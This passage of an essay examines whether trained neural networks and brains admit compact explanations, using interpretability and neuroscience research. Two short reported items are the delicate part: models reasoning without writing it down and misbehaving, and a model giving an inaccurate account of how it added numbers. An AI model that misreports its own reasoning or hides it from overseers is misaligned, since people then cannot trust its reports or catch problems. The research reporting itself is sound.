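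A clock face shows why this works. On a clock face, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 8 + 10 all give 6. The midpoints of the first two pairs both lie in the direction of 3 from the centre. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, on the same line through the centre. Every sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

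The Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, which lies on every line. For a circle where each number is an angle w further round than the last, the two methods give these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. A Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of the sums right when the researchers kept only one of its circles, and 91.4 per cent when they kept three. On a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in this network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

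Researchers can partly predict which method a network will learn. The Clock has to multiply numbers, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from zero to full and found that networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher strength. This regularity concerns mechanisms and not just loss, so it is the kind of pocket of reducibility that Wolfram doubts anyone will find useful.

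Most of the networks used neither method, however. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent among networks with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work. These results show that it is risky to generalise from one network that somebody has managed to explain, though they don't show that the remaining networks are unintelligible.

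The variety may also be smaller than it looks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 17 is the only number below 35 that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. Each circle in a network similarly narrows down the answer, and several together identify it. Whether two networks do the same thing therefore depends on how much detail the description keeps, as it did for coarse-grained cellular automata.

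### Measuring an explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of how well someone understands a network, which could help resolve disagreements about whether a network is understood. The measure is how much computation it takes to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy. Someone who understands nothing about the network has to run it on every input, but understanding how it works lets them skip most of the cases.

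They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so for the inputs 5, 9, 20 and 21, about 77 per cent of the attention goes to 21 and nearly all the rest to 20. The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies that use this account to different degrees. Four of them give a sense of the range:

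| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Split the network into its three paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use how attention and copying work | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also reduce attention to its main direction | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers someone would still have to measure to know how the network behaves, assuming the explanation is correct. The proofs that leave fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter.

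The second strategy relies on a theorem that if one of these networks is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that mix them. Using the theorem reduces the work by a factor of about four million and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The saving grows with the length of the list, because each extra number multiplies the work of running every input by at least 64, while the work of the second strategy grows only with the square of the length. The strategy is therefore a shortcut by the strict standard for irreducibility, which disregards constant factors. It shortens the work of establishing a fact about the network's accuracy over all inputs, but not the work of finding its answer for any one of them.

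Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation doesn't account for everything in the network. The network computes its attention, in effect, by multiplying several matrices together. One simple component of the product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so the rest hardly affects the result. But a shorter proof simplifies each matrix before multiplying, which leaves a small error in each. The proof then has to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way, which makes the guarantee worthless. For example, if a hundred errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is typically about 10, but in the worst case it is 100.

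In the trained networks, the errors didn't accumulate like this, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why. This is close to Wolfram's idea, but on a much smaller scale. The networks have a mechanism that people can follow and a residue with no apparent structure. The residue prevents the proof, but the simple explanation still holds because it predicts what the network does. The researchers suggest that arguments about typical behavior might succeed where worst-case proofs fail.

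### Whether striking behaviour must have a reason

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to develop such arguments. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. In 2025 the center turned Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture.

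The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. For a circuit C that reads and writes 3n bits, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. A random-looking circuit is very unlikely to have this property by chance. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also does. One would expect about a thousand such cases, and the probability of none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have the property for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns final zeros into ones.

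According to the conjecture, there is an algorithm V that runs in polynomial time, reads a circuit C and a string of advice π, and meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit C that has the property P, there is some advice π, of a length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice serves as the explanation, since it points V to whatever structure in the circuit produces the property. If the second condition required 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means, roughly, that every puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt this. Requiring only 99 per cent makes the claim much weaker, because V may accept some circuits that lack the property. A follow-up post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows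 that under a further plausible assumption a weak version implies stronger ones. Nobody has proved any version, and the center thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

The Alignment Research Center cares about circuits because a trained network is also surprising. Its loss is far lower than that of a network with random weights, and the conjecture's general idea implies that something in the weights accounts for this. This view conflicts less than it seems to with Wolfram's claim that no human-level story exists, because the center doesn't require an explanation that people can understand. It wants one that a computer can use, for example to estimate how often a model will fail badly. An explanation a million pages long would satisfy the center and be consistent with Wolfram's claim.

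The disagreement is over whether "it happens to work" is enough to explain a trained network's success. Training selects systems that do well on the examples, so success on those examples needs no deeper reason. Finding a rule array that survives for exactly 50 steps is no great coincidence after thousands of trials. But the modular addition network also learned to handle roughly 8,900 unseen sums, and the chance of guessing them all correctly is about one in 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰. Selection on the training examples can't fully explain this, because the memorised table also fit those examples but failed on new sums. So "it happens to work" is a reasonable account of how a network fits its examples but a poor account of how it succeeds far beyond them, which is what people value in machine learning.

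In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center describes an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from its weights. The algorithm is more efficient than running the network on sample inputs when averaged over random choices of weights. Trained weights are harder because they contain structure that the method must first find. He says that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

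He also describes a possible obstacle from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that an efficient observer learns nothing from the code except what the program does. If somebody rewrote a network's weights this way, its method would be hidden even if it were as simple as adding on a circle. Like Naor and Reingold's functions, such a network could be unintelligible without being irreducible. Since nobody can count on being able to understand a finished network from its weights, the center plans to follow the structure as training creates it.

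### Tracing circuits in large models

The networks described so far are tiny, but in March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing for a working language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a more readable network to imitate part of the model. Its units, called features, each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features strengthened which others as the model produced its answer. They then changed the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether the answer changed as they had predicted from the trace.

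When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with that for California, the model answered Sacramento. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. The second path performs addition modulo 10, the same kind of problem that the small transformers solved with circles. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so the researchers could not have learned its actual method by asking it.

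The researchers said the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, a trace covers only part of the computation. In a test on varied text, their best replacement network chose the same next token as the model it imitated about half the time. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to some tokens rather than others.

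Some apparent successes may not be real. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant. They point out that common interpretation methods, even some that intervene in the network, can likewise find plausible explanations in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An explanation should therefore at least do better than what the same method finds in a random network.

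Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how different teams mapped the features of the same model and got different results. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection.

Some explanations of what a network does are provably hard to find. In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how hard it is to find a circuit, a part of a network that is enough to produce some behaviour. Finding the smallest circuit that gives the network's answer for one input is NP-hard, and finding one that works for all inputs appears to be harder still. Many such problems stay hard even if an approximate answer will do.

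Relaxing the question can make it easy. Suppose we only want a circuit that works for one input and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. We start with no neurons and add them back one by one until the circuit gives the right answer. The last neuron added is essential, because the circuit failed without it. This takes at most one test per neuron, though the circuit may be far larger than necessary.

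Hardness results of this kind concern how long it takes to find an explanation, not whether one exists. For example, the product of two large primes has a short explanation, the two primes, which anyone can check by multiplying, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. The results also concern only the worst case, like the theorems about finding the best weights.

### Why the laboratories changed course

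In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its main goal was no longer to fully understand how models work by breaking them into interpretable components (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, co-written by Neel Nanda, who reverse-engineered the modular addition network.

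These decisions are some evidence for Wolfram's view, since both groups had strong reasons to continue if success looked close, and Lindsey's team has found a complete account difficult. But Lindsey first cites urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text may no longer reveal problems. Some have also misbehaved in ways that call for investigating what they were "thinking". A team can abandon even an achievable goal because something else is more urgent.

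*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by the Goodfire researcher Cammarata, is less pessimistic. It argues that poor tools and ordinary design faults made networks look more tangled than they are. Cammarata thinks many researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space, so that nobody can read the neurons directly. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". What it detects looks like an arbitrary mixture to anyone who hasn't watched it develop.

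In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of the neuron responses he counted have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related ones, and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job. Even if he is right, knowing what every neuron responds to would only partly explain the model. In the Clock and Pizza networks, researchers could describe the circles exactly but still had to work out what the network did with them.

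Interpretability research would presumably be about as hard as it is now if networks were irreducible, but also if explanations existed and were long, or if the tools were bad. Compact proofs suggest a way to tell these cases apart. Researchers could choose a fixed share of a network's behaviour to explain and measure how the length of the shortest explanation grows with network size. If it grew as fast as the networks, that would strongly support Wolfram's view. So far researchers have made such measurements only on toy networks, which had substantial shortcuts.

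### Whether networks converge

A general theory of what happens inside networks would be easier to develop if different networks formed similar internal representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks approach a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

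Their main comparison between pictures and text used about a thousand photographs with captions. For each photograph, they found the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. They did the same for the captions in a language model and counted how many of the ten matched. Language models that predicted text better had more matches with the vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, or between one and two matches out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so the overlap is real but far from a common representation.

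The result also depends on how one measures similarity. Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed in 2026 that some scores rise just because networks are wider or deeper. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that photographs no longer went with their captions, and measured what score the same networks got by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence disappeared for measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the items. The networks still had similar sets of close neighbours for each item, but the exact distances between those neighbours no longer matched.

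Different networks thus seem to represent the same things as similar, and a general theory could use this regularity. We can learn less from it about how networks compute, because a Clock network and a Pizza network can place the numbers on the same circles, with the same neighbours, and then add them by different methods.

### Power and understandability

Wolfram also holds that a system forced to be understandable would lose most of its power. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured a version of this trade-off. They trained transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, with as few as one in a thousand non-zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections to follow.

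These sparse models were much easier to read. On a set of simple tasks, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. One task was to close a string in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In this circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and attention then copies the type to the end of the string.

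A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser made it easier to understand but less capable. Larger models could be both more capable and easier to understand, but the researchers had trouble keeping them understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

So Wolfram's trade-off is real for this method, and no company would accept such a loss of efficiency in its main product. But this is the loss from one way of making networks readable, and part of it probably comes from hardware designed for ordinary, dense calculations. It also doesn't show that the lost efficiency came from irreducible computation, since packing several simple mechanisms into the same neurons would also save space and make the network just as hard to read.

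In other cases, networks have become easier to interpret as they improved. Cammarata could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network. He retrained it with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep layers learn, and readability was a side effect. In the modular addition network, too, the method that worked on new sums was the one that people can understand.

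Whether a system's solution is tangled or orderly may depend on what the system has to be good at. The need to be small favours tangled solutions, as in Wolfram's smallest rule arrays, but the need to be right on cases outside the training data can favour orderly ones, because a rule that covers many cases usually has some structure that people can describe. Large networks are under both pressures, and nobody knows which is stronger.

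In 1953 Henry Rice published a proof that no general method can decide, from a program's text, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This may seem to settle the matter in Wolfram's favour. To see why the theorem holds, suppose some method could always decide whether a program computes the squares of numbers. Given any program H, we could write a new program that first runs H and then squares its input. The new program computes squares only if H eventually stops, so the method would also decide whether H stops. Turing proved that no method can always do this.

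Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through a network, because the theorem needs programs that can run forever and a single pass always finishes. If the length of the input is limited, there are also only finitely many inputs. A computer can therefore, in principle, decide any question about what the network computes by running every input, as Gross and colleagues did. For a model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, however, the number of inputs has about 4,700 digits. Checking them all would take too much work in practice, an obstacle that Rice's theorem doesn't address. The theorem does apply to language models that can write and reread an unlimited amount of text, since they can carry out any computation.

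Even then, it rules out only a method that works for every program, so it doesn't stop anyone from understanding a particular one. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The team wrote seL4 in C, a language to which Rice's theorem fully applies. The proof was more than 20 times as long as the program, even though the team had designed seL4 for verification from the start.

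## Theories of the brain

Wolfram's argument applies to the brain only if evolution and learning select irreducible processes there, as he thinks training does in machines. His evidence about selection comes from cellular automata he evolved on a computer, and he hasn't tested the idea on brain recordings.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram describes how a human brain reduces signals from a few million sensors, mostly in the eyes and skin, to a small stream of decisions about what to do next. About 100 billion neurons with perhaps 100 trillion connections do this work, and he says most of their activity is "mired in computational irreducibility". In his account, conscious experience is a thin thread drawn from this activity, and for many purposes it consists of separate concepts, such as "rock". He suggests that a concept may correspond to an attractor, a state that a network's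 activity settles into from many different starting points.

The outside world is full of irreducible processes too, but an animal has to act before they finish. Wolfram thinks brains do this by finding pockets of reducibility in the world, which let them predict what will happen without simulating every detail. Someone catching a ball, for example, doesn't need to know what each air molecule does. Wolfram also thinks brains do something weaker than general computation. Adults can hold only about five to seven items in working memory, which is one reason they can't run programs in their heads.

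These views are compatible, because the brain could use shortcuts to predict the world even if there is no shortcut for predicting the brain. The neurons that predict the ball's flight could do so by a process that nobody can summarise. But if concepts are attractors, the brain's activity has large-scale features that stay the same while the details vary, and neuroscientists may be able to describe those features.

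Brains are also noisy, unlike Wolfram's automata. Ganguli points out that every intermediate step of a biological computation is slow and unreliable, and that synapses, the connections between neurons, can fail. In rule 30, changing a single cell alters an ever wider part of the pattern. A brain that relied on a long computation like this would keep getting different answers unless it corrected its errors. Reliable behaviour therefore probably depends on features that noise doesn't disturb. Wolfram's later automata support this, since they mostly became simple when they had to work exactly despite random changes. But complexity returned when he tolerated small errors, and animals can survive many small errors.

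### A short recipe for a complicated brain

In 2019 Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording reached a conclusion close to Wolfram's by a different argument. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a neural network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, which contain what it has learned about what many kinds of object look like. The code is much easier to understand than the weights. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains are similar, and that the rules by which brains develop and learn may be far simpler than the resulting connections and responses. They think neuroscience would benefit from studying those rules more.

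The human genome has about three billion letters, each of which is one of four, so it holds at most six billion bits. Specifying the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one would take over 16,000 times as much information, even at one bit per connection. The genome must therefore work through general rules, with experience and chance supplying the rest.

*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review, describes such a compact account as containing the network's architecture, the objective it optimises and its learning algorithm. It identifies the training data as a gap and raises the question of whether a description of how vision works must include all of ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs that many vision networks learn from. A compact theory would need a short statement of which regularities in the data matter, which theorists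 have begun to provide for text.

This argument is about the length of a description, while Wolfram's is about the work a computation takes. A telephone directory, for example, has no short description because the numbers follow no rule, but looking up a name takes almost no work. The millionth row of rule 30 has a very short description, but there is apparently no shortcut for computing it. A trained brain could lack a short description, a computational shortcut, or both.

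Lillicrap and Kording's view allows for a general theory of how brains develop and learn. Neuroscientists might discover the principles by which the visual cortex forms in every mammal without ever being able to explain what each neuron in it does. Wolfram leaves some room for this, since he accepts general statements about how easily an adaptive process finds a solution. But knowing the rules that produce a system isn't the same as having a theory of how the system behaves, as rule 30 shows. Theorists have found laws that connect how artificial networks are built and trained to some of the results. Neuroscientists would have to do the same without knowing the brain's learning rule, or whether the brain optimises any single objective.

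### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Researchers can read every weight in an artificial network and rerun it under identical conditions, but neuroscientists can't do either with a brain. They record from a small fraction of the neurons, often for less than an hour, and don't know the equations that relate a neuron's inputs to its output. The human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and the proteins at each synapse are similarly diverse.

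Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked what would happen if all these obstacles disappeared. They took the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so a computer could simulate it exactly. Jonas and Kording ran the start of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated them as three behaviours of an animal. They recorded the state of every transistor and applied standard methods from neuroscience:

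| Method | Result | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Disable transistors one at a time | 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and the other 385 stopped only some | The transistors perform simple functions, such as addition, and none is specific to a game |
| Look for what each transistor responds to | A few responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | None of the five examples shown is directly related to that brightness |
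| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resembled brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether activity in one region predicts activity in another | In Pitfall, one storage unit, the accumulator, seemed not to affect the others | It does affect them |
| Summarise all the activity in six signals | Some signals matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

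The methods missed the kind of account an engineering student learns, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on a few stored numbers and moves on to the next. According to *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), neuroscientists usually want a similar account of the brain, a simplified story of how a system transforms information. Such an account corresponds roughly to the middle of the three levels of explanation that the neuroscientist David Marr described, which are, from highest to lowest: the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry it out. For an adding machine, the problem is addition, the procedure is carrying digits from one column to the next, and the parts may be gears or transistors. A narrative explanation in Wolfram's sense belongs to the middle level.

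This experiment tests methods and doesn't show whether brains have such a procedure. The chip has a full explanation that these methods failed to find, so neuroscience's failure to find one for the brain is weak evidence that none exists. But a small team designed the chip in parts that people can understand, while brains evolved without that constraint. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains. They also note that the games involve many operations at once. Disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation.

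The chip is another example of a system that people can explain but not always predict. Engineers understand it at every level, yet they can't say what an arbitrary program will do without running it. A brain could likewise be organised in a way we can understand and still carry out some computations whose results can't be predicted without going through the steps.

### A compass in the fly's brain

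Neuroscientists have found intelligible procedures in some circuits, and the clearest case is the fruit fly's sense of direction. Decades ago, theorists proposed that a brain could store a heading in a ring attractor, a circuit whose neurons form a ring, each with its own preferred heading. Neurons with similar preferences excite one another, and all of them inhibit the rest, so only one cluster of neurons, called the bump, can stay active. The bump's position on the ring represents the heading, and signals about turning move it around the ring.

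The theory predicts that there should be only one bump at a time, that it should persist in darkness, and that when it drifts it should move gradually to neighbouring positions. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested these predictions in flies tethered under a microscope. They had genetically altered the neurons so that a laser could activate any small group of them. When they created a second bump, the original one faded away. After they switched the laser off, the artificial bump settled at a normal strength, then either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly round the ring. In a simpler circuit where the strongest neuron just silences the others, the bump would sometimes have jumped to a distant position. Because the artificial bump behaved like a natural one, these neurons must be part of the compass rather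 than merely copying activity from elsewhere.

The fly's ring has very few neurons, which seemed to be a problem. Theorists had assumed that a bump in a small ring would roll towards a few favoured positions, ignore slow turns and respond unevenly to fast ones. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, looked for these faults in flies walking on a ball in the dark. In several flies they found none, so they revised the theory. When the fly isn't turning, their model is

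τ dhⱼ/dt = −hⱼ + (1/N) Σₖ [J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ)] φ(hₖ) + c

Here hⱼ is the total input to neuron j, θⱼ is its preferred heading, N is the number of neurons, φ is the ReLU, and c is a constant input. J_E sets the strength of local excitation, and J_I, which is negative, sets the strength of the inhibition.

We can work out when the bump stays wherever it is. Measure the angle θⱼ of each neuron from the bump's centre. A small shift of the bump changes each active neuron's input in proportion to sin θⱼ. The first term on the right makes this change decay, and the excitation builds it up again. The two balance exactly when

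J_E = N / Σⱼ sin²θⱼ

where the sum covers only the active neurons. With six neurons in the ring and three of them active, at −60°, 0° and 60°, the sum is 0.75 + 0 + 0.75 = 1.5, so J_E must be 4. With two active neurons it must be 12, and with four, 2.4. At these values even a ring of six can hold any heading. At values in between, the bump drifts towards favoured positions. The disadvantage of so small a ring is that noise and slight errors in tuning easily upset it.

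Other insects seem to use the same principle with different wiring. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the circuits of the fly and the locust and found that both can work as ring attractors. The fly's circuit responds faster to turns, and the locust's tolerates more noise. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, a review from April 2026, lists similar heading signals in monarch butterflies and rodents. It also notes that the fly's bump may jump or become unstable when experimenters create a conflict between what the fly sees and how it moves.

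### Grid cells and the torus

A rat's sense of position is a two-dimensional version of the same idea. A grid cell is a neuron that fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular hexagonal pattern. Grid cells come in modules, whose cells have the same pattern shifted by different amounts. If the rat walks one full spacing in either of two directions, the same combination of cells becomes active again. The module's activity therefore loops in both directions, so its possible states form a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface.

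Any set of cells with these patterns would trace out a torus as the rat explores an open floor. Attractor theory also predicts that the connections between the cells keep their activity on the same torus in any environment and even during sleep. Models in which the pattern comes from incoming signals don't predict this.

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested the prediction on six modules in three rats. They treated the activity at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension per cell, then reduced the space to six dimensions. Next they put a ball around every point and let the balls grow until they merged. Holes appear and close during this process, and the ones that last longest reveal the overall shape. A torus is a single piece with two loops and one enclosed cavity, whereas a sphere has a cavity but no loops.

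All six modules had the signature of a torus while the rats foraged on an open floor. The torus also persisted on a track shaped like a wagon wheel, even though the track distorted the cells' regular patterns. The researchers also found it in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The module where they found it in neither had only 72 recorded grid cells, which may be too few to detect it. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus in mice too, even though they ran on a wheel with their heads fixed and could move in only one dimension.

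The evidence for a particular mechanism is weaker in grid cells than in the fly. Gardner and colleagues recorded the cells but didn't push their activity to a new place on the torus to see whether it stayed there. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) found that rhythmic activity also plays a key role in the appearance of the torus, so the connections between the cells may not fully explain it.

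Both findings meet the three tests for a pocket of reducibility. The regularities exist, researchers have found them, and heading and position matter to animals as well as to scientists. The findings also describe how a brain processes information, which Wolfram doubts that a collective signal like an EEG will do. It remains uncertain how far such successes extend. Because a heading is one angle and a position on a floor is two numbers, theorists could guess the shape of the representation before anyone recorded it, but nobody can do that for the meaning of a sentence.

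### Simulating a brain from its wiring

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. With a connectome, researchers can simulate a circuit before anyone understands it. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated the fruit fly brain using a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In their model, a signal from one neuron raises or lowers the voltage of the next in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The voltage gradually leaks away, but if it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. For example, if each synapse added 0.3 millivolts and a neuron fired at 7 millivolts above its resting level, 24 synapses would have to be active together to make it fire. The strength of a single synapse is the model's only free parameter.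 The rest comes from the connectome and earlier research.

To test the model, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but predicting "no" for every type would have been right for 87 per cent. The better evidence for the model is that 10 of its 11 "yes" predictions were correct, whereas choosing 11 types at random would have given one or two.

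The exact wiring mattered, unlike the exact arrangement of the molecules in a gas. Simulating sugar on the fly's taste neurons always activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, but when the researchers shuffled the strengths of the connections, this happened in only one of 100 simulations. The model's neurons are silent unless something excites them, so the model can't represent a neuron that works by silencing an inhibitor. It also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond.

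In 2026 developers began to connect such models to bodies and games. The company Eon Systems said it had linked a fly brain model to a simulated body and produced several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March that the brain model was based on Shiu and colleagues' paper, and that the company hadn't yet released the new part, the link to the body. Later in the year the Janelia research campus released a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has about 166,700 neurons according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). Videos soon showed virtual flies playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't run all the way from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly, for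 instance, had trained so much on one piece of music that it hardly used its visual input and couldn't play other pieces.

In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues modeled the mouse's visual cortex from its activity instead of its wiring. They trained a neural network on recordings from several mice watching videos. The network accurately predicted how neurons would respond to new videos, and it needed only a little data to do the same for a new mouse. It also predicted the neurons' anatomical types and their responses to kinds of images it hadn't trained on, such as moving dots. Researchers can run experiments on such a model that would take far too long in an animal. But the model is itself a trained network, and how it works also needs explaining.

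A simulation that copies a brain in full detail is not a general theory in the sense used here, because it has no compact set of principles that covers many brains. It would also be what Wolfram expects, a process that people can only run and watch. The fly model goes further because it replaces the chemistry of every neuron with the same simple rule, and its successes suggest that feeding depends little on the details left out. It also helped researchers look for an explanation. By silencing simulated neurons one at a time, Shiu and colleagues narrowed the model's 127,400 neurons to 14 that respond to sugar, can trigger feeding and are needed for it. A circuit of that size is small enough to study by ordinary methods. Experiments confirmed some of these neurons' predicted roles and contradicted others.

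### Whether brains can be modelled at all

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further than Wolfram by claiming that nobody can model a brain adequately on a computer. Many natural systems obey equations that have no exact solution, and small errors in an approximation grow until the prediction is useless. Landgrebe and Smith argue that brains are such systems, so a computer can't emulate one, and that brains therefore aren't computers. They also argue that people get by in everyday life by some means other than computation, because the world is full of systems that no computer can model adequately.

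Jonathan Simon, a philosopher in Montreal (not the Simon of learning mechanics), defends the opposite view in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024). He accepts, for the sake of argument, that some systems can't be modelled adequately. He replies to the argument from everyday life that people don't get by with these systems if "getting by" means doing as well as someone with accurate models of them, since people can't foresee next month's weather either. If it means something less demanding, computation may be enough, because a rough model is often useful.

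He finds a similar ambiguity in the argument about emulation. Emulating a brain could mean reproducing the exact course of one individual brain, or building something that works like a brain of that type. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, illustrates the difference. Its motion is chaotic, so a computer model soon departs from the motion of any particular pendulum, but it still behaves like a double pendulum. Similarly, even if a computer can't track one brain exactly, it may still be able to emulate brains as a type, and brains may still compute.

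Wolfram would reject Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion, because he regards brains as entirely computational. Irreducibility is also a different obstacle from the one they describe. A computer can model an irreducible process perfectly, but only by running every step, whereas Landgrebe and Smith think no adequate model is available. The fly model is evidence against applying their claim to every brain circuit, since it predicted most of one circuit's behaviour despite being very simplified. It doesn't show whether a human brain, which has nearly a million times as many neurons, can be modelled adequately. A general theory would in any case concern brains as a type, so it wouldn't have to predict how any particular brain behaves.

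### One science for brains and machines

Ganguli proposes a single science of intelligence that would draw on physics, neuroscience and AI. His main historical example is the memory model that John Hopfield based on the physics of magnets in 1982. Each memory is an attractor, so a network that starts from part of a memory settles into the whole. The model influenced neuroscience, led to early forms of deep learning and is closely related to the transformer.

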